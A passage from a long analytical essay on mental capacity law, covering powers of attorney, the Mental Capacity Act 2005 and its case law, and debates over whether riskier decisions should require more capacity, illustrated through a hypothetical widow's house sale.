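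The law presumably leaves capable principals to protect themselves, but some would struggle to do so. Whitton's common risk factors for financial abuse include isolation and physical or emotional dependence on the abuser, as well as cognitive impairment. A widow can be lonely and housebound for years before she loses capacity. An immediate power puts her at risk of abuse during those years, which Whitton's account of a watchful principal leaves out.

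A springing power protects her no better than an immediate one after she loses capacity, because the daughter then has the same access under either. Investigations can also be slow to help at that stage. The Office of the Public Guardian aims to finish them in 70 working days but took 198 on average in 2025–26.

Stricter rules on powers of attorney could backfire, too. English and Wolff warned that the public would turn to other arrangements with more room for abuse. A widow who finds the paperwork too hard might add her daughter's name to her bank account, which would make the money partly her daughter's.

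### Escrow, co-agents and monitors

One compromise is escrow, in which the widow leaves a signed immediate power with a lawyer. When the bank later sees the power, it is already in force and needs no certificate. The lawyer can also release it early if the widow calls to say she has broken her hip. But the lawyer, who may have no medical training and no right to her records, now has to decide when she has lost capacity. If the lawyer has retired, or the daughter never knew about the arrangement, the power may never be used. Escrow also gives up the years of shared decisions that Whitton values most. And it works only if no copies are in circulation, since under the 2006 Act a photocopy generally has the same effect as the original.

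If the widow names the daughter and Thomas as co-agents, the 2006 Act lets each act alone unless the document says otherwise, so she would have two people to watch and neither would be a check on the other. If she requires them to agree, Whitton warns, they may reach a deadlock that only a guardianship can break, and banks may demand proof that both consented. English law instead requires agents to act together if the principal makes no choice. When one agent dies, the whole power can then fail unless the principal has named a replacement or provided otherwise.

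In England she can also require her agents to make some decisions together and let them make others separately, which seems a better use of a second agent. *LP12 Make and register your lasting power of attorney* gives the example of agents who must act together to sell or let the house but may act separately on everything else. Kernisan reports five safeguards from a 2018 American Bar Association brief, including a similar one that requires a second signature for major transactions. The others are requiring the agent to account to a third person, letting a third person revoke the agent's authority, limiting gifts, and barring the agent from changing who inherits accounts or insurance.

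Whitton doubts that many principals can find a monitor, because most struggle to think of one trustworthy person, and the ideal monitor would usually be their first choice as agent. This seems too pessimistic when the monitor's job is small. Thomas may be too frail or busy to run his sister's affairs but able to read a monthly bank statement and ask about a large withdrawal.

Whitton's objections are stronger against requiring agents to account to a court once the principal loses capacity, as the legal scholar Carolyn Dessin had proposed. A court cannot check the accounts without a full inventory of the widow's property, which costs money and exposes her finances. If the duty starts at incapacity, somebody must establish incapacity, and the family faces the same dispute that an immediate power avoids. An agent who is stealing can also leave assets off the inventory. When Whitton wrote, North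 Carolina had such a requirement but let principals waive it.

Private accounts avoid the court and can start at once. The widow could have the bank send statements to Thomas from the day she signs, so that he already knows what normal spending looks like when she stops checking it herself. She gives up some privacy. Thomas can catch a theft only after it has happened, so he also needs the right to suspend or revoke her daughter's authority. Of the compromises, this one protects her most, because it works both before and after she loses capacity, while escrow protects her only as long as the document stays with the lawyer.

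She could also keep the largest decision, whether to sell the house, for herself. The English guide suggests an instruction that forbids agents to make any decision about selling it while the principal has mental capacity. Her daughter could then pay the gas bill from the first day without a certificate, but before she could sell the house, someone would have to judge whether her mother could still make that particular decision.

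## Judging capacity one decision at a time

A certificate that the widow cannot manage her property applies to all of it, from the sale of her house to a birthday cheque for her grandson. She may still be able to decide about the cheque even if she can no longer decide about the house. On the functional view, her daughter should take over a decision only if the widow cannot make it when it falls due, and nobody should declare the widow incapable in general.

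The argument for judging capacity one decision at a time is that people lose their abilities unevenly. The official English guide, *LP12 Make and register your lasting power of attorney*, gives the example of someone who can choose what to buy for dinner but cannot understand and arrange home insurance. A diagnosis is a poor guide to which decisions a person can still make. In *Assessment of Patients’ Competence to Consent to Treatment*, the psychiatrist Paul Appelbaum (2007) estimates that more than half of patients with mild-to-moderate dementia may have trouble making treatment decisions, though many may not. Among patients admitted to hospital with depression, 20 to 25% may have such trouble.

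A single declaration will therefore be wrong about some of the widow's decisions, whenever her brother Thomas makes it. If he declares her incapable as soon as she can't follow a house sale, her daughter also gains authority over the birthday cheque, a wrongful override. If he waits until she can't manage the cheque either, she may sign away the house in the meantime, a case of missed incapacity. Judging the two decisions separately can avoid both errors.

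English court records support this argument, though less strongly than one might expect. Kane, Ruck Keene and colleagues (2021), in *Applying decision-making capacity criteria in practice*, analysed 131 published judgments that explained why someone did or did not have capacity. About half dealt with more than one decision, but the judge found in only ten that the person could make some of the decisions and not others. However, published cases tend to concern serious and closely related matters, such as where someone should live and what care they should receive. Everyday choices, such as what to have for lunch, don't go to court, so the judgments leave out the decisions that people are likely to remain able to make longest.

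### The test in the Mental Capacity Act 2005

England's 2005 Act adopts the functional approach, and the UK Supreme Court's *A Local Authority v JB* (2021) is the leading explanation of how it works. Two of the five principles in section 1 of the Act apply once someone else has started deciding for the widow. That person must act in her best interests and consider whether a less restrictive option would do. The other three principles limit when anyone may start deciding for her.

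The daughter must first presume that her widowed mother has capacity. Anyone who claims otherwise has to prove that incapacity is more likely than not, so if the evidence is evenly balanced, the mother decides.

Nobody may treat the widow as unable to decide until they have taken "all practicable steps" to help her. Her daughter might read the neighbour's offer aloud, write the price in large figures or wait until her mother has slept. According to the UK Supreme Court, a challenge to someone's capacity fails if the challenger cannot show that such steps were taken. The help can be substantial, as in *JB*, where the local authority hired a psychologist to teach a man what he did not understand.

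The Act also protects unwise choices. A poor price may prompt the daughter to ask her mother some questions, but she cannot treat the price itself as proof of incapacity.

Section 3 then lists what a person must be able to do. She cannot make a decision if she is unable to do any one of these things:

- understand the information relevant to the decision;
- retain that information;
- use or weigh it in making the decision;
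- communicate the decision by any means, which could include squeezing a hand or blinking.

The section's test is easier to meet than the list suggests. The widow counts as understanding the offer if she can follow an explanation in simple language or pictures. She has to retain the information only long enough to decide, so it doesn't matter if she forgets the conversation by evening.

"Use or weigh" covers people who know the facts but cannot act on them. In one judgment that Kane and colleagues quote, a woman's compulsion to avoid calories had become "the card that trumps all others". She could have understood the facts about starvation and still been unable to decide about food.

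Section 2 also requires the inability to result from something that permanently or temporarily impairs or disturbs how the mind or brain works. If the widow cannot weigh an offer because her daughter has hidden the valuation from her, she does not lack capacity. No one can infer incapacity merely from her age, her appearance, or a condition or behaviour that might lead people to make unjustified assumptions about her.

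### Which question comes first

The man in *JB* was 38 and autistic, and he wanted a sexual relationship. He understood the mechanics of sex, pregnancy and disease, and he knew that he could refuse, but he believed that a woman who had agreed could not change her mind partway through. The first judge held that he had the capacity to consent to sexual relations. The Court of Appeal ruled that the decision was whether to *engage in* sexual relations, since he wanted to initiate them, and that understanding this decision requires understanding that the other person must consent throughout. The Supreme Court agreed. The man's abilities had not changed, but redefining the decision changed the information he needed to understand.

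Because so much depends on the wording, courts now settle it first. In a 2023 case that a legal website describes in Mental Capacity Law and Policy's *A capacity masterclass from MacDonald J*, the judge worked through four questions in order:

1. What decision does the person have to make?
2. What information is relevant to it?
3. Is the person unable to make the decision?
4. If so, is that because of an impairment or disturbance of the mind or brain?

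The case concerned R, a pregnant prisoner whose baby had almost stopped growing. Her doctors recommended a caesarean section. The Official Solicitor, who represents people who may lack capacity, proposed defining the decision to cover every way of giving birth. MacDonald thought this too wide, because the doctors could offer only one safe option. He defined the decision as whether to have the operation, and treated the alternatives as part of the information R needed to make it.

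He drew up that information by imagining what an ordinary patient would ask, such as why the doctors wanted to operate, how safe it was for her and the baby, and what would happen if she refused. R could say that the operation meant cutting open her "tummy", but she could not retain the information long enough to weigh it. Her doctors had not formally diagnosed her, but MacDonald held that the Act did not require a diagnosis, and accepted a psychiatrist's evidence that she probably had a learning disability.

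Relevant information includes the reasonably foreseeable consequences of deciding either way, or of not deciding. In *JB*, the UK Supreme Court held that these include consequences for other people. If the widow's son lives with her, she should understand that he would lose his home too. But courts must not demand more foresight or more detailed analysis from her than people with full capacity use. She needs to know that she will have to move out, but not how the proceeds will be taxed.

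*LP12 Make and register your lasting power of attorney*, which the government updated in April 2026, still tells readers to ask the questions in the opposite order: first whether the person has a problem with the functioning of their mind or brain, then whether that problem prevents them from making the decision. A daughter who knows her mother has dementia will immediately answer "yes" to the first question, and may then take every odd remark as a symptom. If she follows *JB*, she has to find something her mother cannot do before she looks for a medical explanation.

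In December 2024, the Court of Appeal showed how strong that explanation must be in a ruling about an 18-year-old man known as ZX. According to Mental Capacity Law and Policy's *Capacity, sexual relations and public protection*, he had a history of non-consensual sexual activity and diagnoses that included attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). A psychiatrist argued that his disorders made him impulsive, so he could not use what he knew about consent "in the moment". The trial judge rejected the claim of impulsivity, describing ZX as "cunning" and able to plan, but still found that he lacked capacity.

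The Court of Appeal overturned the finding and ordered a fresh assessment. ZX's record was at least as consistent with understanding consent and choosing to ignore it. The trial judge had looked for "a connection" between the disorders and the inability to use the information, but the law required a "clear causative nexus", meaning that the disorder must cause the inability.

This matters for the widow because dementia and a bad bargain together can easily look like incapacity. Her daughter has to explain how the dementia caused the bargain. She might show that memory loss stops her mother from retaining the valuation long enough to compare it with the neighbour's offer. If her mother remembers both figures and still prefers the neighbour's offer, the dementia has not caused the choice.

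### The four abilities

Many doctors and researchers use a slightly different list. Appelbaum and the psychologist Thomas Grisso set out four abilities in *Assessing patients' capacities to consent to treatment* (1988): communicating a choice, understanding relevant information, appreciating the situation and its consequences, and reasoning with the information. Appelbaum later published sample questions for each. The last column below adapts that approach to the sale of the house.

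| Ability | In the 2005 Act | In the four-abilities model | What the daughter might ask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding | Yes | Yes | What is he offering, and what is the house worth? |
| Retaining | Yes | Not separately | Can you tell me again what he offered? |
| Appreciating | Not by name | Yes | Where will you sleep after the sale? |
| Reasoning | As "use or weigh" | Yes | What makes his offer better than selling to someone else? |
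| Communicating | Yes | Yes | Have you decided? |

The main difference is appreciation, which means applying the facts to oneself. The widow might understand that people who sell a house have to leave it, but not appreciate that this applies to her, and still expect to sleep in her own bedroom after the sale.

The drafters of the 2005 Act left out the word "appreciation" because they expected complications. English judges rely on the idea anyway. Kane and colleagues found it in 585 of the 1,416 passages they analysed, more than any other reason for finding that someone had or lacked capacity. Judges sometimes treated it as part of understanding and sometimes as part of using or weighing. In 42% of the passages, they did not link their reason to any of the Act's four criteria. Northern Ireland put appreciation into its 2016 Act. Lynch, Taggart and Campbell's *Mental Capacity Act (Northern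 Ireland) 2016* (2017) says the government wanted the test to cover people whose delusions or lack of insight distort how they see their situation.

Including appreciation makes the test more realistic, but also easier to misuse. A patient who rejects her doctor's opinion may seem to lack insight when she simply disagrees. Researchers also measure appreciation in different ways. According to the review *Assessment of decisional capacity*, some instruments test whether patients acknowledge their illness, and others whether they can foresee the results of a choice.

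One of Appelbaum's cases shows the difference between disagreeing with a doctor and failing to appreciate one's situation. A 75-year-old woman with a gangrenous foot refuses an amputation because she has lived long enough and wants to die with her body intact. Her doctor notices that she seems confused and depressed. If she knows that she will probably die without the operation and can weigh that against her reasons, she has capacity, even if her doctor disagrees with her choice. She would fail on appreciation if she refused because she believed the foot was healing.

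The widow's daughter can use the same distinction between values and beliefs. "I don't care about the money" is a value, and her mother is entitled to it. "He'll give the house back when I need it" is a belief about what will happen, and the daughter can check whether he has promised to do so.

### A power that follows the test

A power of attorney can make the agent's authority depend on whether the principal can make the particular decision at hand. Under section 11(7) of the *Mental Capacity Act 2005*, an agent for health and welfare may make a decision only if the principal cannot make it, or if the agent reasonably believes that she cannot.

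No single event starts the daughter's authority under such a power. She might choose her mother's care agency on the same afternoon that her mother decides what the carer will cook. If her mother is able to choose an agency next month, after a better explanation, her mother can make that choice herself without a court order or certificate of recovery.

The words "reasonably believes" make this workable, because the daughter can't ask a judge before every appointment and needs protection if she takes care and still gets it wrong. But they also leave her to judge the limits of her own authority. A short written record would help both women. Mental Capacity Law and Policy reports that, in R's case, MacDonald thought professionals should at least note the decision, the relevant information, how they explained it and what happened. The daughter could do that in four lines, which Thomas could read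 later.

A power over money can start before the principal loses capacity if the document allows it, but the government guidance *Property and financial affairs attorneys* still requires her permission while she has capacity. The daughter cannot use the power to overrule her mother on a decision her mother can still make.

A principal may undo this flexibility by accident. *LP12 Make and register your lasting power of attorney* offers a sample instruction that lets agents act only after a written medical opinion that the principal can no longer manage her property and finances. This replaces a judgement about each decision with a single certificate covering everything, much like the statement Thomas would sign under the widow's American power. She could instead require an opinion about the particular decision, but her daughter would then need a new one for each decision. Requiring an opinion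 only for the sale of the house would probably give her the most protection for the least trouble.

### Four decisions for the widow

Suppose the widow lives in England and has moderate dementia. Her daughter holds registered powers for both welfare and money.

To choose soup for lunch, the mother needs to know roughly what there is to eat and be able to say or point to what she wants. It makes no difference if she has forgotten that she had soup yesterday. A welfare power can cover diet, but because she can make this choice herself, her daughter can suggest vegetables but has no authority over the lunch.

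Next she wants to send her grandson £50 for his birthday. She needs to understand who will receive the money, that she will not get it back and that she can afford it. She understands all this even though she can no longer follow her bank statements. The decision is therefore hers, and her daughter may write the cheque with her permission.

If the widow couldn't make that decision, her daughter could still send a birthday present, since agents may make customary gifts that the principal can afford. But under the rules in *Property and financial affairs attorneys*, she would have to apply to the Court of Protection before making an interest-free loan from her mother's money, even if her mother had made such loans before. While the widow has capacity, she can be as generous as she likes. A finding of incapacity therefore transfers the decision to her daughter and also removes some of the options.

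Then the neighbour offers the widow £200,000 for her house, which is worth £300,000. The relevant information includes both prices, that she will have to leave, where she might live and whether the remaining money would pay for care. Her daughter gets a written valuation, takes her to see a flat and talks to her on two different mornings. Each time, the widow says that she likes the neighbour and will carry on sleeping upstairs after he has bought the house. Her dementia prevents her from connecting the sale with moving out, so she cannot make this decision and her daughter may make it for her.

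The result would be different if the widow said, "I know he's paying too little. He drove me to hospital for ten years, and I'm moving in with my sister." Her diagnosis and the price would be the same, but she would have capacity. If she lacks it, her daughter must get legal advice before selling below market value. The daughter should also consider the sale together with where her mother will live. France-Hayhurst's *Capacity and converging areas of decision-making* explains that the Court of Protection has warned against judging connected decisions "in silos".

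The widow's last decision is whom to name as her agent. She may still be able to make it, even though it looks larger than selling a house because the agent may go on to make hundreds of decisions. The clearest explanation of why is in section 3 of the Uniform Law Commission's *Uniform Health-Care Decisions Act* (2023), an American model statute.

To choose a treatment under section 3, a patient must understand the nature and consequences of the decision, including its main risks and benefits. To appoint an agent, she must recognise who the agent is and understand the general nature of their relationship. In both cases she must also be willing and able to communicate her decision, with help if necessary.

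The official comment describes someone who knows that she wants her adult child to make her health-care decisions, and that appointing the child will achieve this, but who cannot understand the risks and benefits of particular treatments. She can appoint an agent but may be unable to leave instructions about those treatments. Choosing a treatment would require her to absorb and compare unfamiliar facts, whereas she can choose her daughter based on what she has known about her for fifty years.

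The lower requirement lets someone with dementia choose her own agent when she can no longer judge the treatments herself. But a persuasive relative might get himself appointed by someone who cannot follow what he will then decide. The same low requirement applies to revoking the appointment (Section 3), which partly addresses this risk. A widow who cannot compare two cancer drugs may still be able to dismiss her agent.

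English law may demand more for a lasting power. *LP12 Make and register your lasting power of attorney* requires the principal to make all the choices in the document, including how several agents should work together, and says that nobody can make a power for someone who can no longer make these choices independently. The widow might recognise and trust her daughter but still find the form too complicated. She would be more likely to manage a simple document with one agent.

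### The disability-rights objection

The UN's disability committee monitors a convention that guarantees disabled people legal capacity on an equal basis with others. In its General Comment No. 1 (2014), the committee condemned even functional tests of capacity as discriminatory. It also objected that using them means presuming to measure the inner workings of another person's mind and then denying a basic right to anyone who fails.

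In the committee's view, the widow should never lose the legal authority to decide about her house. The state should offer her support, such as a trusted friend to explain the sale or someone who understands how she communicates. If serious efforts fail to establish what she wants, others should act on the best interpretation of her will and preferences rather than on what they think is best for her.

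The committee applied the same reasoning to documents people sign in advance. The person signing should decide when the document takes effect and when it stops, but the trigger should not be an assessment that she lacks mental capacity. This would rule out a doctor's certificate under section 109 of the American Act on property powers and the test in section 11(7) of the English Act. The widow could still choose the day she moves into a care home as the trigger.

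The charge of discrimination is hard to dismiss. Suppose a healthy man of forty sells his house for a third less than its value because he hasn't thought about what rent will cost. Under the 2005 Act nobody else can make the decision for him, because no impairment explains his mistake. The widow makes the same mistake because of dementia, and her daughter takes over.

Supporters of capacity laws reply that the functional test measures a particular ability at a particular time and does not depend on disability. But Lynch and colleagues, who broadly favour Northern Ireland's Act, concede that this reply does not fully work for a law that also requires an impairment. They think the requirement arguably breaches the convention's rule that a disability can never justify taking away someone's liberty.

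A legislature could remove the impairment requirement. Section 3 of the American health-care Act of 2023 defines capacity without one, although a clinician who finds that a patient lacks capacity must still record an opinion on the cause. Without the requirement, the law would treat the widow and the man of forty alike, but both could lose the right to decide. The requirement also protects people from interference. ZX won his appeal partly because the trial judge had not shown that a disorder caused his supposed inability.

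Another reply, from Kane and colleagues, is that nobody who wants to abandon mental capacity has yet proposed a replacement that could serve all its ethical, legal and social functions. In the house sale, the widow wants to sell to the neighbour and to go on sleeping upstairs. If she never grasps the conflict, however often her supporters explain it, they must choose which wish to carry out. They would be making the decision for her while describing it as hers, and she might find that harder to challenge than an open finding of incapacity.

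Mental Capacity Law and Policy argues, more modestly, that a decision meets the convention's requirements if it is as fully reasoned as MacDonald's, in which anyone can see what R had to understand and why she could not. This addresses the worry about hidden or careless judgements, but not the committee's claim that no judgement of this kind should remove a right. Most families will also never write anything so thorough.

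The committee makes a much stronger case for support than against ever finding incapacity, and lawmakers have largely accepted the case for support. The 2023 American Act defines "supported decision making" as help from people the patient chooses, and a patient who can decide with that help has capacity. England requires practicable help before anyone is found to lack capacity. The remaining dispute is about people who cannot decide even with help.

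Countries that changed their laws still face that problem. Northern Ireland's 2016 Act replaced most of its separate mental health law with a law based on capacity and best interests that applies whatever the illness. Before the Act was fully in force, Lynch and colleagues warned that staff might slip into finding people incapable because they made foolish choices, and so restrict them more than before.

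Peru in 2018 and Colombia in 2019 went further and replaced guardianship with support for most disabled adults. Both still allow a judge to appoint a supporter for someone who cannot express her wishes by any means. This exception is much narrower than the English test, and it would not cover the widow, who says clearly that she wants to sell. But a judge must still decide when a person has reached that point, and the supporter must then work out what she would have wanted.

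## Whether riskier decisions should require more capacity

Judging the widow's capacity one decision at a time leaves open how much capacity each decision requires, since understanding, reasoning and the other abilities come in degrees. Many doctors and philosophers think the requirement should depend on what she stands to lose. She might then need a firmer grasp of a house sale than of a £50 cheque before she could go ahead, even if both were equally easy to understand.

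The debate is mostly about medical treatment, and its participants usually write "competence" where English law uses "capacity". *Should Assessments of Decision-Making Capacity Be Risk-Sensitive?* (Berens and Kim, 2022) found 41 publications since 1984 that took a position. Twenty-two supported raising the required level of ability with the risk, 12 supported raising only the required proof, and seven rejected both ideas.

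### The sliding scale

The ethicist James Drane proposed the best-known version in 1985. Culver and Gert (1990), in *The Inadequacy of Incompetence*, set out its three levels before attacking them:

| The patient's decision | What she must show |
|---|---|
| Agreeing to a safe, effective treatment with few alternatives | She is aware of her situation and says yes |
| Choosing when the diagnosis is doubtful, the treatment is risky or may fail, or there are real alternatives | She understands the risks and results of each option and decides on that basis |
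| Making a dangerous choice that doctors and the public would think irrational | She gives reasons showing that she has thought through the medical issues and related them to her values |

Suppose the widow catches pneumonia, and her doctor recommends antibiotics that will almost certainly cure it. A nod is enough to show capacity under Drane's lowest standard, but if she refuses, she has to meet his highest. Her reasons for refusing may be unscientific or unpopular, but not "purely private or idiosyncratic".

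Buchanan and Brock (1989), in *Deciding for Others*, gave the fullest defence of requiring more capacity for riskier decisions. A finding of capacity determines whether a patient's choice stands or someone else chooses for her, so they argue that it should serve both her self-determination and her well-being. They also argue that no single level of ability can balance the two in every case, because the possible harm varies. An assessor should compare the likely risks and benefits of her choice with those of the alternatives. She needs only a low level of ability if her choice is much better, but a high level if it is much worse. They concede that no weighting of the two values is uniquely correct.

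Two invented patients in Fogal and Schwan's *Ditching Decision-Making Capacity* show the appeal of this view. Hansel and Gretel each have an infected toe and refuse to let doctors amputate it, partly because both are moderately paranoid. They have the same mental abilities and face equally complex choices. But Hansel has other illnesses, so if the infection spreads again it will almost certainly kill him, while Gretel's doctors could treat hers. Fogal and Schwan think the doctors should overrule Hansel but not Gretel. A fixed capacity threshold doesn't allow this, because any threshold high enough for doctors to overrule Hansel would also have them overrule Gretel.

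Some critics, including the bioethicist Mark Wicclair, reply that risky decisions seem to need more ability only because they are often more complicated. A decision-specific test already allows for complexity. But the riskier of two decisions can be the simpler one. The widow may understand that she could die without antibiotics, yet be unable to compare two home insurance policies, where a mistake would cost her little.

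*Autonomy, Competence and Non-interference* (Roberts, 2017) presents a risk-sensitive standard as a protection against paternalism, because a person who demonstrates enough competence for a decision gains a right to be left alone. But English law presumes capacity, so the widow starts with that right and does not have to demonstrate competence to gain it.

The sliding scale is common in practice. Fogal and Schwan note that the American Psychiatric Association endorses it in its guidelines, as do the American Bar Association and the American Psychological Association in their joint guidelines. In the interview study *Difficult Capacity Cases*, several psychiatrists who assess hospital patients described requiring more capacity as the risk rises. In one case, an assessor found that a woman with anorexia and trouble swallowing lacked capacity to decide what to eat. A speech and language therapist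 then explained that the risk of choking was lower than staff had thought, and a psychiatrist found that she had capacity. The two findings came from different assessors, so the lower risk may not fully explain the change.

### Competent to accept but not to refuse

Under the sliding scale, the widow can be competent to accept the antibiotics and at the same time incompetent to refuse them. Buchanan and Brock accept this result, but Wicclair and Culver and Gert think it defeats the theory. If the doctor will honor her consent but not her refusal, the widow isn't making the decision.

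Den Hartogh (2015), in *Do we need a threshold conception of competence?*, explains that having the authority to decide means that your decision counts whatever it is. Drivers who accept a government's authority over the roads, for example, will drive on whichever side it chooses. A patient whose choice counts only when her doctor agrees with it lacks this authority.

Culver and Gert illustrate the point with a patient who is himself a doctor. He is briefly depressed, wishes to die and refuses treatment for a condition that is disabling but not life-threatening. He understands his condition as well as his doctors do, so he is competent on Drane's scale. When his illness becomes life-threatening, he refuses again for the same reasons. He is now incompetent on that scale unless he can give better reasons, although his mental state is the same. In another of their examples, two doctors agree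 on what a patient understands but disagree about how dangerous his symptoms are, so they reach opposite conclusions about his competence.

Culver and Gert think doctors should override some refusals by competent patients. They describe a severely depressed man who is starving himself to death and refuses electroconvulsive therapy, though he understands that it would probably cure him. They would call him competent but treat him by force because his choice is irrational. By this they mean that he faces death or serious, permanent injury and has no adequate reason for accepting it. They count a reason as adequate if any significant group of competent people does.

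Buchanan and Brock object that a power to overrule competent patients would invite intolerable abuse, because doctors would call unusual values irrational. Culver and Gert think patients would be freer if doctors admitted when they were overruling a competent patient. Den Hartogh thinks the two sides differ only in words, because both use the same mixture of ability and risk to decide whether to respect a choice. That is right about the result in any one case, but the words still matter to a patient who wants to challenge the result. If the real objection is that the patient will die, evidence that he understands his illness does not answer it.

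### Are they different tasks?

Brock replies that accepting and refusing come from different reasoning, so a person may be competent to do one but not the other. The philosopher Ian Wilks offers the analogy of a mediocre acrobat who may be competent to walk a tightrope with a safety net but not without one, though he is equally likely to fall either way.

Pickering, Newton-Howes and Walker answer that the net affects the acrobat's safety but not his competence, according to Douglas (2022) in *A Pragmatic Argument for an Acceptance-Refusal Asymmetry in Competence Requirements*. They see no logical link between how risky a choice is and how much ability it requires. The title of a follow-up, *Risk-relativity is still a nonsense* (2022), suggests that the critics have not softened their view.

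Schöne-Seifert (2017), in *Patients' Decision-Making Competence*, adds that Wilks should have compared the patient's decision with the acrobat's decision to perform without a net. To make that decision, the acrobat needs a realistic view of his own skill and of what a fall would do to him, whether he ends up saying yes or no. Similarly, the benefit of taking antibiotics is largely avoiding the risks of going without them, so the widow can't understand one side of the choice without the other.

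This seems decisive against separate standards for "yes" and "no", but it still allows a higher standard for the whole choice whenever one of the options is dangerous. Den Hartogh argues that the task is always to choose among options, and that the risks are part of it.

The house sale shows a drawback of this change. Accepting the neighbour's offer is dangerous, but refusing it is safe. If the widow fails a higher standard applied to the whole choice, she also loses her authority to refuse. Her daughter could then sell the house to someone else even though the widow insists on keeping it.

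Families and doctors rarely notice this, because they seldom test a person who agrees with them. Den Hartogh defends this practice because testing everyone would be far more intrusive. But if the widow refuses the antibiotics, fails a test and then changes her mind, he says her agreement is no more valid than her refusal was, and the doctor still needs consent from whoever represents her.

### Keeping the ability fixed and varying the proof

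The other reply keeps the required ability the same and changes how sure an assessor must be that the person has it. Douglas separates the true standard of competence, which nobody can choose, from the test that doctors use to estimate whether a patient meets it. A test that leads doctors to override fewer competent patients will also miss more cases of incapacity, so he would take into account how much harm each error would do when setting the test.

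Douglas gives no formula, but a simple one follows from this trade-off. Let *p* be the probability that the widow lacks capacity for the decision, *W* the harm of wrongful override and *M* the harm of missed incapacity. If her daughter overrides her, the expected harm is (1 − *p*) × *W*, because the override is a mistake only if the widow is capable. If her daughter defers, the expected harm is *p* × *M*. Overriding does less expected harm when *p* × *M* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *W*, which rearranges to:

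*p* > *W* / (*W* + *M*)

Suppose that blocking the birthday cheque would do 8 units of harm (*W*) if the widow is capable, and that allowing it would do 2 (*M*) if she isn't. The bar is 8/(8 + 2), or 0.8, so her daughter should write the cheque as asked unless she is more than 80% sure that her mother cannot make the decision. For the house, suppose *W* is still 8 but *M* is 72. The bar drops to 8/(8 + 72), or 0.1, so her daughter should block the sale even if she thinks her mother is 85% likely to be capable.

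The formula also accounts for the difference between accepting and refusing treatment. Doctors usually offer treatments that are good for the patient, as Douglas points out, so an incapable patient who accepts will probably get the treatment she should have. *M* is then close to zero and the bar close to 1. If she refuses, *M* may be the loss of her life. The doctor can therefore apply a lenient test when she accepts and a strict one when she refuses, without claiming that her abilities differ.

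That leniency depends on who makes the offer. Neither the neighbour nor a nephew who wants to borrow the widow's savings has a duty to propose what is good for her, so "yes" is the answer that needs checking when the offer comes from them.

Berens and Kim found no publication that criticized the proof version, but they did find disagreement about whether it differs in practice from a sliding scale. Culver and Gert's example of the depressed doctor suggests that it can. If everyone is certain that he is competent, *p* is zero and no amount of danger can justify overruling him under the proof version, whereas under Drane's scale danger alone may be enough.

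Assessors are rarely that certain, though, and more evidence about the patient will not always make them so. Douglas notes that they may be unsure how much ability a person needs as well as how much she has. Two assessors could agree on exactly what the widow understands about the sale and still doubt whether it is enough. If they resolve that doubt by considering the stakes, they are doing almost what Drane recommended.

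### What the formula leaves out

In the house example, only *M* rose with the stakes, but *W* often rises too. If the daughter blocks the sale when the widow is capable, the widow may lose her chance to repay a friend and to choose where she spends her last years. If *W* is also 72, the bar returns to 0.5. Multiplying both harms by ten doesn't change it. A grave decision therefore lowers the bar only if it makes missed incapacity worse relative to wrongful override.

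Den Hartogh mentions two things that should affect *W*: how far the choice expresses the values the person lives by, and how invasive it would be to overrule her. Making someone wear a moped helmet, for example, intrudes much less than medicating her by force or locking her up.

The formula also leaves out the harm done by a correct override. Den Hartogh describes people with dementia who feel frustrated and demeaned when others no longer allow them to cook or spend their own money, even if the decision to stop them was right. If a correct override does harm *C*, the bar becomes *W* / (*W* + *M* − *C*). For the cheque, if *C* is 2, the bar is 8/8, or 1, so the daughter should never intervene, because stopping her mother would do as much harm as the mistake it prevented.

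The greatest weakness is that nobody can measure these numbers. Suppose the daughter and Thomas both think there is a 30% chance that the widow lacks capacity to sell, and both set *W* at 8. The daughter puts *M* at 72, so her bar is 8/80, or 0.1, and she concludes that she must step in. Thomas thinks the remaining money would still pay for his sister's care, so he puts *M* at 12. His bar is 8/20, or 0.4, and he would let her sell, even though he and the daughter agree about her capacity. The daughter also has a reason to choose a high *M* if she expects to inherit the house.

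### What English law does

English law does not let the daughter choose the threshold. Its standard of proof, "more likely than not", applies to every decision and in effect sets the threshold at 0.5. In the formula, this amounts to treating the two errors as equally harmful. That will be wrong for many decisions, but a fixed threshold makes it harder for relatives and doctors to take control by stressing the danger.

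The Mental Capacity Act protects unwise choices, which rules out Culver and Gert's solution for any decision that only the Act governs. But the Act forbids finding someone incapable "merely" because a decision is unwise, and that word leaves some room for argument. The textbook *A Clinician's Brief Guide to the Mental Capacity Act* tells doctors that the threshold depends partly on the consequences of the decision. A reviewer of the book accepts that the consequences may be relevant, but argues that a higher threshold for harmful or repeatedly unwise choices goes against the Act.

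Doctors who favour a sliding scale can cite *Re T*, a 1992 case about refusing treatment, in which the court said, "The more serious the decision, the greater the capacity required." Yet the same judgment upheld a patient's right to choose for reasons that are "rational, irrational, unknown or even non-existent". Since the 2005 Act, the safest reading of the first remark is probably that more serious decisions tend to have more consequences for a person to understand.

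In 2015, a hospital asked a judge to rule that a woman known as C was incompetent to refuse life-saving dialysis. The judge held that the consequences of a decision for a person's welfare are irrelevant to whether she is competent to make it. *Harmful Choices, the Case of C, and Decision-Making Competence* (Pickering, Newton-Howes and Young, 2022) argues instead that the harmfulness of a choice should sometimes lead to a finding of incapacity.

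Two of these three also wrote the attack on risk-related standards with Walker. The two positions are compatible if a harmful choice is evidence about the person's mind but does not change how much ability she needs. If a woman who has always guarded her savings suddenly gives them away, her family has some reason to question her capacity. In the formula, that raises *p*. But an assessor who also lowers the threshold because of the same loss counts the harm twice.

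Using harm as evidence also requires agreement on what harm is. Schantz and Fox, in *The Nature of Harm*, reply that philosophers have argued about this for fifty years without settling it. Most people would call death from refusing dialysis a harm, but C evidently did not think it was worse than the life she was offered.

### Judgements hidden in "use or weigh"

Even when the threshold is fixed, some of the assessor's values enter through the wording of the test. Banner (2012), in *Unreasonable reasons*, imagines telling a man at a crossing that a lorry is speeding through the red lights. He understands, but steps out in front of it. An onlooker would say that he had failed to use the information. The onlooker would be judging that a person who wants to live ought to have responded differently, without having observed any fault in the man's thinking.

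Banner argues that assessors make the same kind of judgement when they decide whether a patient can "use or weigh" information, and that this judgement may concern the patient's beliefs, values or emotions. Beliefs are often the easiest to judge. One woman refused a hysterectomy because she wanted children and believed she had none, although she had two, both grown up. But a strange belief does not by itself make a patient incompetent. In a 1994 case, a man with schizophrenia who thought he was a world-famous doctor refused to have a gangrenous limb amputated, and the court found him competent because the delusion did not affect that decision.

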